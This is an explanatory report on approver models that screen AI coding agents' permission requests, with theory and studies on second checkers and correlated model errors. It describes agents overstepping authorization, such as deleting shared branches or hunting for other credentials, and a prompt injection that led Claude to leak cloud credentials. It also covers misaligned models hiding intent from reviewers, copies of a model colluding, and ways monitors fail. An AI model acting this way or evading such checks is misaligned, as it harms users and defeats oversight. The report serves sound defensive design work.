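# Approver models that lean toward refusing AI agents' permission requests

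## How an AI agent's permission request is decided

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. It can open files, run programs and send data over a network, and it keeps taking such steps until it judges the task finished. Each step is a tool call, in which the model writes an instruction in a fixed format and the software executes it. Most tool calls are harmless, but a few could do serious or lasting harm, such as deleting data that other people rely on or sending files outside a company. Such a step is called a privileged action if the agent may not take it without approval. The software holds it back until a person or an automated system approves the permission request.

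Until spring 2026, people who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents either answered the agents' permission requests themselves or switched the requests off. Both companies now offer a second AI model, called an approver or gatekeeper, that approves or denies requests in the user's place and does none of the agent's work. An open design question is whether an approver should deliberately lean toward refusal, accepting more needless refusals in exchange for fewer disasters.

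### One coding task, three ways to decide

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web shop's checkout page and then "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code. Some branches are on the developer's own machine and others are on a server the whole team uses. The agent reads the source code, edits a file and runs the tests. Then it lists the branches on the shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

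That last step comes from a real incident, one of several that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from the company's internal log. The developer's request was vague and may have referred only to the branches on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible.

The agent doesn't need to request permission for the earlier steps if it works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do. OpenAI says that by default its coding agent, Codex, can read files almost anywhere but can write only inside the project folder and has no internet access. The operating system enforces these limits on every command the agent starts. So the agent can fix the checkout page without asking, but the sandbox blocks a command to a remote server.

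In the oldest arrangement, an agent that reaches a permission boundary stops, shows a person the command and waits for a decision. Rules can reduce the number of prompts. Under manual permissions in Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, rules and saved approvals let the Copilot agent take some actions without asking, and the user confirms the rest, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. Manual approval leaves the decision to the person who best knows what they intended, but it interrupts them constantly, and in practice they approve nearly everything.

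A user who tires of the prompts can switch to bypass mode, in which the agent runs with no permission checks. OpenAI calls this mode Full Access, and Anthropic calls its switch for it "dangerously skip permissions". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still stops a few commands in this mode, such as one that would erase the user's home directory. Nearly everything else runs immediately, including the deletion of the team's branches. Anthropic advises using the mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

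An approver model is a compromise between these two. The agent keeps working without a person at hand, but the approver still examines the risky steps. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are the best documented, and they differ mainly in which actions the approver examines.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, an approver model answers Claude Code's permission requests. In the March 2026 design, a tool call could pass through three tiers, and only the last involved the approver.

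Claude Code first checks whether the call uses a tool that cannot change anything, such as one for reading or searching files, or matches a rule the user has written to allow particular commands. If so, the call runs. Some users had written rules so broad that almost any program could run without review, such as one allowing any command that starts the Python interpreter. Claude Code therefore sets the broadest rules aside when a session enters auto mode. The next tier exempts edits to files inside the project folder, since the developer can inspect them later in the version history. Deleting branches on a server fits neither exemption, so the command goes to the classifier.

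The approver is the classifier, which in March was a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6 applying a written policy. Customers can edit the parts of the policy that define which systems count as trusted, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to allow, but the rest is fixed. By default, only the project's own repository counts as trusted. More than twenty default rules cover actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, use untrusted code or services, skip review, or affect other people's work.

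The classifier checks an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, and then what the user said. In this last check, whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up branches does not authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

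The classifier reaches its verdict in up to two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no, with no reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model receives the same material again with a different closing instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. This second verdict is final.

The split saves money because most actions clear the filter and the model reasons only about the rest. It also removes most of the filter's mistaken refusals, but lets a few more dangerous actions through. Anthropic says auto mode would block the branch deletion. The agent would then receive the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to bypass the block. It might list the old branches and ask which ones to remove. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude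 Code turns to the user.

Agents can also delegate work to other agents, which is a problem for any approver that infers authorization from the user's messages. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a message from the user, so everything in it appears authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still distinguish the agent's own idea from the user's request.

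According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released auto mode on March 24, 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on July 10. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. An update of October 22 scheduled the same change in most Claude apps on those plans for the following week. By late November, in current versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan and cloud provider, except in organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Scripted runs with no permission mode set still start in manual mode.

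The approver now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers perform the check as part of the agent's model requests. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. The approver also checks changes to certain protected files, such as those that hold Claude Code's configuration, even when a user's rule would allow them. Anthropic has added hard denials for actions the approver should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them anyway must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

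The user can consent to most other blocked actions in the conversation, but the consent has to be specific. For example, "you can force-push" does not authorize a force push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, because the user also has to name the branch. Similarly, the developer in the example would have to say which branches the agent may delete.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why the reviewer is separate from the main agent. The main agent is rewarded in training for completing the user's task, so it may come to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

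Here the sandbox determines which actions need review, whereas Claude Code uses its tiers for this. Actions within the sandbox's limits run without review. A request goes to the reviewer only when the agent tries to run a command with extra permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders, use an external tool that requires approval, or open a new website in a browser. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes who answers requests but leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

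In the running example, the agent fixes the checkout page without review. Its command to delete branches needs network access, which the default sandbox blocks, so Codex sends the reviewer the exact command and a compact transcript of the session. The reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and in April it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. It can make read-only checks for missing context but rarely does. It weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact, then returns a verdict and a rationale.

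OpenAI wants the reviewer to stop deletions that are hard to reverse but approve nominally risky actions that the user explicitly requested. The outcome therefore depends on whether "clean up old branches" counts as an explicit request to delete branches on the team's server, much as it does in auto mode. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews. The user can also approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

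The two designs leave different gaps. A command that wipes a folder inside the project can run in Codex without review, because the sandbox permits writing there. Claude Code would normally send the same command to its classifier, because its exemption for work inside the project covers file edits and not commands in general. The operating system enforces the Codex boundary whatever the agent intends, while auto mode relies more on a model's judgment. Users can combine the two methods, since Claude Code also has an optional sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that this sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs and not its file-editing tools.

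Less has been published about Auto-review since April. In May, the user was still the default reviewer in Codex, and Auto-review was an alternative setting. OpenAI released a new version around the start of August. In October, it revised a review check for its coding agents after two internal incidents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*. OpenAI reported that by November it was also using Auto-review, alongside sandboxing and other controls, for agents that run persistently.

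### Why an agent attempts something dangerous

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent may try something it shouldn't. The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials to use. The agent may also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy. It may be the target of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page the agent reads to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. Finally, the agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this last case in practice.

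An approver can block the action whatever its cause, but some causes are harder to detect than others. An attempt to post passwords to an unknown website looks wrong by itself, but an overeager action looks like ordinary problem-solving and would often be acceptable if the user had asked for it. An approver can tell that the command to delete the branches is improper only by comparing it with what the developer said. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes, the causes for which it had real examples.

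Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a misaligned model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make its requests look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. A stricter reviewer might refuse more of the benign-looking requests, but it would not stop damage inside the sandbox.

### The two errors, and what it means to lean toward refusal

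An approver can make a wrong denial, which is refusing an action that was safe and authorized (a false positive), or a miss, which is approving one that was dangerous or unauthorized (a false negative). Blocking the deletion would be a wrong denial if the developer had asked to delete exactly those branches, and allowing it would be a miss if the developer meant only local branches. The command is the same in both cases, so an approver that doesn't fully know what the developer meant cannot always avoid both errors.

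An approver can choose which error to risk. If there is an estimated 30% chance that the deletion is unauthorized, an approver that refuses only when harm is more likely than not would allow it. An approver that refuses at anything above 10% would stop it. The second approver is denial-biased, meaning that it refuses when in doubt, so it makes more wrong denials and fewer misses. Each company's approver gets its lean from the wording of its instructions and the model's own judgment, not from an explicit number.

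By this definition neither system is denial-biased as a whole, although both have strict parts. In auto mode, only the fast filter is instructed to err toward blocking. An action stays blocked only if the reasoning stage agrees, so the full classifier never refuses more than the reasoning stage would alone. The filter's strictness determines how many actions the reasoning stage reviews. Auto mode's narrow interpretation of consent and its default of denying an action when no verdict arrives both push toward refusal, but the reasoning stage, which makes the final decision, has no general instruction to refuse when in doubt.

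Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions that OpenAI published from its internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Most requests in ordinary coding work are harmless and even a strict reviewer should approve them, so a high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is lenient. Even if all seven denials were mistaken, wrong denials would make up only about 1% of requests. The approval rate does not similarly limit wrong approvals, and the snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous.

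There is room for an approver that refuses more requests. The closest published example is the fast filter in Anthropic's auto mode. When Anthropic tested the filter without the reasoning stage that normally follows it, it missed fewer dangerous actions than the full classifier but refused many more safe ones. Anthropic judged this a poor tradeoff for a general coding product, but it could be worthwhile where a single miss would destroy something that no one can restore.

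## Does a separate approver help? Evidence from organizations

OpenAI uses a separate reviewer so that an agent under pressure to finish its task does not judge its own requests. Organizations have long applied the same reasoning to people, through a rule that accountants and security engineers call separation of duties. Whoever asks for or carries out a sensitive action may not also approve it. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice should not also release the payment, and someone who requests access to a sensitive computer system should not also grant it.

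The rule protects against both dishonesty and mistakes. A clerk who wants to steal has to deceive or recruit a colleague, and if a clerk mistypes an account number, a colleague may notice. Either protection can fail without the other. An observant colleague who shares in the proceeds won't stop a theft, and an honest colleague who signs without looking won't catch the typo. An overeager AI agent has a bit of both problems, because the pressure to finish may distort its judgment about what the user allowed, even though it isn't trying to steal anything.

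### What a second screen does to the two errors

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out the standard theory, which models organizations as arrangements of people who sometimes reject good projects and sometimes accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every screener approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

An agent and an approver form a hierarchy. The agent screens actions first by proposing only those it judges acceptable, and the approver then screens the proposals. Suppose that each lets through 20% of bad actions and rejects 5% of good ones, and that their errors are independent. An action runs only if both let it through, so the pair lets through 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of bad actions and 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of good ones, rejecting the other 9.75%. Compared with the agent alone, the pair lets through a fifth as many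 bad actions and rejects almost twice as many good ones.

Requiring a second approval therefore makes a system refuse more often, even if the approver is no stricter than the agent. A polyarchy, where either screen can approve an action, refuses less often. With the same two screens, it would let through 36% of bad actions and reject only 0.25% of good ones.

Claude Code's auto mode combines a hierarchy with a polyarchy. The agent and the classifier form a hierarchy, because an action runs only if the agent proposes it and the classifier allows it. Within the classifier, the fast filter and the reasoning stage form a polyarchy, because either one can clear an action. This makes the full classifier more lenient than the filter alone.

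The value of a second screen depends partly on how rare bad actions are. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 possible actions, of which 10 are bad. With one screen, 2 bad actions run and about 50 good ones are rejected. With two independent screens, the expected number of bad actions that run falls to 0.4, but about 97 good ones are rejected. The second screen therefore rejects about 29 more good actions for each additional bad one it stops. Each evaluation also takes time or money, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) took into account in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* to work out how many screeners an organization should have.

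These figures depend heavily on the approver's errors being independent of the agent's. If both make exactly the same errors, the approver never refuses anything the agent proposes, so the pair lets through 20% of bad actions and rejects 5% of good ones, the same as the agent alone.

They also assume that the first screener stays as careful as before. A clerk who knows that someone else will check the invoice may check it less closely. If the clerk starts letting through 40% of bad invoices instead of 20%, the pair lets through 8%, even though the second person is as accurate as before and the two people's errors are still independent.

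*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large empirical test of the theory, using 609 stock mutual funds that made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. Csaszar used descriptions from the research firm Morningstar to classify how each fund made decisions. In 324 funds a single manager decided, in 233 all the managers had to agree, and in 52 any manager could buy alone. Buying a stock counted as an error if it then did worse than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought, and passing over a stock that did better than that average counted as the opposite error. Because funds choose from different stocks, Csaszar scored each fund against 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks it could have bought.

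The results fit the theory. Funds that required agreement bought about 16 stocks a quarter, compared with 26 for funds where any manager could buy. They also made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The two kinds of error added up to about the same total under every structure, so requiring agreement changed the mix of errors but didn't reduce the total.

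A skilled second approver can reduce the sum of the two error rates, not only exchange one error for another. In the example of the agent and approver, where both have some skill, the sum falls from 25% to 13.75%. Screeners with no skill let through good and bad proposals at the same rate, so their two error rates always add up to 100%, however many of them must agree. Fund managers may do little better than chance because stock returns are so hard to predict, so an approver that can tell dangerous actions from safe ones can do better than the funds did.

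A more serious limitation for the question of adding an approver is that the significant differences were between funds that required agreement and funds where any manager could act alone. The closest comparison to adding an approver is between a single manager and several who must agree, and those differences were in the predicted direction but not significant. Funds also hardly ever changed their structure, so Csaszar could not observe what happened when one added a second decision maker. Other differences between the funds might explain some of the result, though Csaszar controlled for their size, risk and investment style. Structure had no significant relation to errors in selling, which is reassuring because fund managers said they sold semiautomatically, without the deliberation that went into buying.

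### When a second person adds little

The theory treats bad approvals as honest errors. When an official may want to approve something bad, anti-corruption bodies also recommend requiring two people to approve the decision, which they call the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich and found that it increased corruption.

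In each round of the experiment, a participant playing a client could send up to 12 units of money to a participant playing an official. The experimenter tripled whatever the client sent. An official who accepted the money could then keep it and do nothing, or do the client a favor. The favor cost the official 4 units, earned the client 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or a donation to a medical charity. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention bribery. The same people played together for ten rounds, so they could learn whether to trust each other.

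In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two disagreed, they saw each other's choices and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the choice that blocked the deal prevailed, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

Single officials completed 25% of the possible deals. If two such officials had decided independently and both had to agree, they would have completed about 6%. The pairs completed 47% when each official received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they split it. Schickora concludes that the pairs were better at working out what was profitable. Over ten rounds, an official could earn more by rewarding generous clients, who then kept sending money, and in the pairs' discussions arguments for profit displaced concern for the public. The pairs were more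 likely than single officials to return the favor after large bribes, but not after small ones.

In a similar experiment with students in Germany and China, *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found that deciding in groups led to more corruption among both those who paid bribes and those who took them.

Experiments like Schickora's can show cause and effect more clearly than a comparison of mutual funds, because the experimenter sets the decision rule. But in Schickora's game, both officials profited from saying yes and could talk each other into it, and a fixed fee replaced any real risk of getting caught. The experiment shows that a veto offers little protection when the person who holds it gains from approval. It doesn't test a veto held by someone with no stake, such as an auditor whose salary doesn't depend on the deal.

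Hospitals offer a case where nobody gains from a bad approval. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

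The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and a second nurse nearly always took part. But for 92.5% of them, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as what the dose should be. Only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent check. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

Where the rule required a double-check, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where the check was optional, nurses did one for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were a statistically significant 29% lower with a check. Nurses may check more carefully when they see a reason to, or those who ask for a check may be more careful anyway. An observational study can't easily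 separate these explanations.

The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about whether independent checking works. It does show that a hospital can require double-checking, get nearly complete compliance and still have almost no independent checks. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

The wider research has the same gap. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies, of which three were of good quality. One found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Koyama and colleagues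 concluded only that the evidence was insufficient, but a later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites them as having shown that double-checks don't work. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organization, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended using independent checks judiciously.

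Even a beneficial check may have a small effect. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. The original researchers questioned whether this difference was clinically important. The article also warns that double-checks can diffuse responsibility and are vulnerable to distraction because they need a nurse's full attention.

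An ethnographic study of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, describes how this happens in practice. The wards required two registered nurses to sign for each drug. Short of people and time, the nurses met the requirement with primed checks, a process the study calls "performative at best". Some thought an independent check of a familiar drug was pointless. One asked why the whole process had to be repeated for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. The question is reasonable for any single dose, but a checker who reasons this way every time will also approve a wrong dose.

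These cases suggest that, to add protection, a second approver has to examine the request without first hearing the requester's conclusion and should have nothing to gain from approving it. Both people also have to check as carefully as they would if they were checking alone. Requiring a second signature does not guarantee that any of these conditions are met.

### How independent two AI models are

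*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the nursing research, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers that weakened nurses' checks. An approver model avoids some of these problems because it is available whenever the agent needs it and applies the same instructions to the hundredth request as to the first.

Designers can also prevent priming directly, by controlling what the approver sees, as Anthropic does when it hides the agent's explanations from its classifier.

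Good evidence supports moving the decision out of the agent's own conversation, even if the same model makes it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions and computer code. They kept the action the same and varied where it appeared. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, it was part of the model's own output, and the model rated it in the same response or in its next turn.

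Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own output. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a code patch that had followed malicious instructions planted in the code. In another, the models fixed real software bugs and then rated their own fixes. A working fix outscored a faulty one about 99% of the time when the model rated it in a fresh conversation, 92% when it did so in its next turn, and 89% when it did so in the same response. In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the disclosure appeared in its own output.

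Telling a model that it had written something had little effect on the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. So a developer who tests an agent's self-checks on prepared examples may overestimate how well the checks work.

This supports part of OpenAI's argument. The Codex reviewer is a Codex agent, so its independence comes at least partly from its different job and separate conversation. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that a separate conversation alone can make a real difference, but they don't show that it removes every pressure training has put on a model to finish tasks.

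A fresh conversation also can't correct a mistake that the model would make in any conversation. If a model doesn't know that a command affects a shared server, a second copy probably won't know either. Using a different model might help, but different models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. Two models from the same company matched somewhat more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

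*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found much the same. The models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how short pieces of text relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli then compared their answers with those of 100 people per item. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the models err on exactly the same items. Kohli calculated that the nine models together carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, two models would carry about as much as 1.4 independent ones. The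 panel was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on about 94%.

These results are discouraging for majority votes, but an approver has a veto, which can be useful even if a vote is not. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. When most models are wrong, a veto can preserve a correct answer that a majority vote would discard, but it also enforces mistaken objections.

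For a pair of models, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$\text{shared errors} = ab + r\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two models' error rates and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Across 15 models, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These figures come from simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. The models' written answers had similarly correlated errors.

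The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which the agent and the approver each let through 20% of bad actions and reject 5% of good ones. It assumes the correlation is the same for both kinds of error.

| Correlation between errors | Bad actions that both let through | Approver's miss rate on bad actions the agent proposes | Good actions that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
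| 0 (independent) | 4.0% | 20% | 9.75% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 8.2% | 41% | 8.5% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% | 49% | 8.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% | 100% | 5% |

When the agent and approver are models from one family, the approver halves the number of bad actions that run. If their errors were independent, it would cut that number by four-fifths. The third column matters most to anyone deploying an approver, because the approver sees only the bad actions that its agent has already mistaken for good ones, and it is more likely to misjudge those too. In this example, an approver that misses 20% of bad actions in general would miss about half of those its own agent proposes.

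Switching to another model family helps only a little. In the example, the share of bad actions that run falls from 9.8% to 8.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found that the actual effect was small and inconsistent. With one method of reading the models, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often than pairs from one family (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, they did so slightly more often (8.9% against 8.4%). Rates for individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%.

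Using a more accurate approver may help more than using one from a different model family. If the approver in the example came from the agent's own family but let through 10% of bad actions instead of 20%, 6.3% of bad actions would run. More accurate models also tend to have more correlated errors, which would cancel some of this gain. But even if the correlation rose to 0.5, 8.0% would run, still slightly fewer than with an approver from a different family that let through 20%. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better in their tests both at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended.

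The percentages in the table are not forecasts. The correlations come from two models that separately judged the same factual claims, not permission requests. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. On the other hand, both models in these studies saw the same material, whereas a designer can give an approver different information from the agent's.

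If a web page contains a prompt injection and both the agent and the approver read it, the same text may mislead both. An approver that sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, as in auto mode, doesn't read the page unless the agent copies part of it into a command. But it may also lack context that would show an action is safe.

Choosing a different model family could matter more if the agent were misaligned. Khullar and colleagues mention researchers' concern that a model might knowingly let an action pass because it recognized that the action came from another copy of itself. The two models would then resemble Schickora's officials, who both gained from saying yes. The correlations above measure shared mistakes, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

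A separate approver can help even if its errors aren't independent of the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues point out that developers can more easily evaluate, monitor and improve the approval policy when approval has its own model call. Developers can also make the approver stricter without making the agent more hesitant in the rest of its work.

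## Building an approver that leans toward refusal

Making an approver stricter affects only the actions it reviews. A designer therefore has to decide which actions reach the approver, and what information it gets about them, before deciding how to make it lean toward refusal.

### Which actions reach the approver

Some actions need no judgment, so fixed rules can allow or block them instantly and consistently. Searching a project's files, for example, is harmless in any session, and a company may decide that no agent should ever delete its customer database. A sandbox handles actions whose damage it can contain. That leaves the approver with actions that could do harm outside the sandbox and are acceptable only in some circumstances, such as deleting branches on a team's server.

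According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%. A sandbox also helps with harmful requests that an approver would struggle to identify. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a routine-looking prompt that included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. An approver that checks actions against the user's instructions would have little reason to object, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's network and file access would stop such an attack.

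A "hard deny" addresses the same weakness inside the approver. The classifier in auto mode applies Anthropic's current rules in this order:

1. Hard denies block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers leaking data.
2. Soft denies block other risky actions, such as force pushes and production deployments.
3. Exceptions cancel soft denies for actions that a user or organization has cleared in advance.
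4. A specific instruction from the user cancels any soft deny that remains.

A model still has to recognize that an action falls under a hard deny. For actions that must never run, Anthropic therefore recommends a separate deny rule, which Claude Code enforces before it consults the classifier. These rules compare the action with a fixed pattern, so they don't depend on a model's judgment, but they can miss the same command written another way. An organization that needs a firm prohibition can use both a hard deny and a deny rule, with a sandbox as a backup.

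An approver's strictness also depends on who can write its exceptions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a developer's personal exception can override an organization's soft deny, so soft denies can't serve as a firm boundary. Claude Code ignores classifier settings stored in the project's folder, because otherwise anyone able to change the project could add exceptions.

Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but a designer who writes them for everything risks blocking calls the agent needs to make. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into fixed rules for tool calls, and many of the rules didn't work. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. Automatic checks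 repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. The researchers found another faulty rule only by replaying rules over recordings of past sessions. It would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in sessions where the agent had completed its task correctly.

The rules that survived these checks reduced policy violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's calls that changed something. But some cases still need judgment. In a banking test, one rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. An approver could work out that the user wanted to pay that bill, though it might have to read the bill, which an attacker could have written.

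Rules that always allow an action need even more care, because the approver never reviews what they cover. Anthropic's auto mode therefore suspends the broadest ones. They stay in the user's settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed all commands beginning with "python". One user had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks switched off.

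Narrow rules, such as one that lets the agent run a project's tests, stay in force in auto mode and can let through a harmful option that their author didn't foresee. Claude Code has a setting that suspends these rules too, so that the classifier checks nearly every shell command, which adds a delay each time. The setting also gives a strict approver more harmless commands to refuse by mistake. OpenAI advises Codex users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover their normal work, rather than teach the reviewer to approve those requests.

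### What the approver reads

Anthropic chose to give its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after testing several inputs on 52 real overeager actions. The classifier did worse when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own account of events more influence. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic published no error rates for the versions it rejected, and with so few test actions, the differences could be small.

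Showing the approver only the tool calls in effect makes it lean toward refusal, but indiscriminately. It can't distinguish actions the user requested from those the agent chose on its own, so it refuses both. If it also sees the user's messages, it can refuse only the latter. Better information can reduce both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, whereas leaning toward refusal reduces wrong approvals only by adding wrong refusals.

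Hiding tool results also removes evidence the classifier may need. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent issues a command to cancel a job with a particular number. The classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. It also can't use a command's output to confirm that a repository is public, so the user may have to say so. Anthropic accepts this drawback because prompt injections usually enter through tool results. An approver that leans toward refusal will refuse more often in such cases, so it is more important that users can supply the missing fact.

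OpenAI gives its Codex reviewer more to read, including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer therefore has more evidence that an action is safe, but the agent's justifications and any injected text can also influence it. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show that OpenAI chose wrongly, because the Codex reviewer uses a different model and handles only requests to cross the sandbox boundary.

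*Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends a narrower input than either company uses. A separate model would read only the user's latest message and judge whether it explicitly confirms the action the agent is about to take. Malicious text elsewhere in the session couldn't mislead this model, because the model would never read it. But it would also miss consent the user gave earlier, so it seems better suited to a final confirmation than to reviewing every request.

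### Instructions, thresholds and rules for doubtful cases

The simplest way to make an approver lean toward refusal is to tell it to, as Anthropic does with its fast filter. This works with any model, and the instruction takes a minute to change. But an instruction to err toward blocking doesn't specify whether to block at a 10% or a 40% chance of harm, and a new model may interpret the same words differently. The developer has to test the approver to find out how strongly it leans.

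A threshold is more precise. The approver gives each action a score, and the designer chooses the score at which it refuses. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small guard model that works in nearly this way, except that it has three possible answers: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse. If refusal is the most probable answer, the model refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities it assigns to executing ($p_E$) and asking ($p_A$), and executes only if

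$$\frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A} \ge \tau$$

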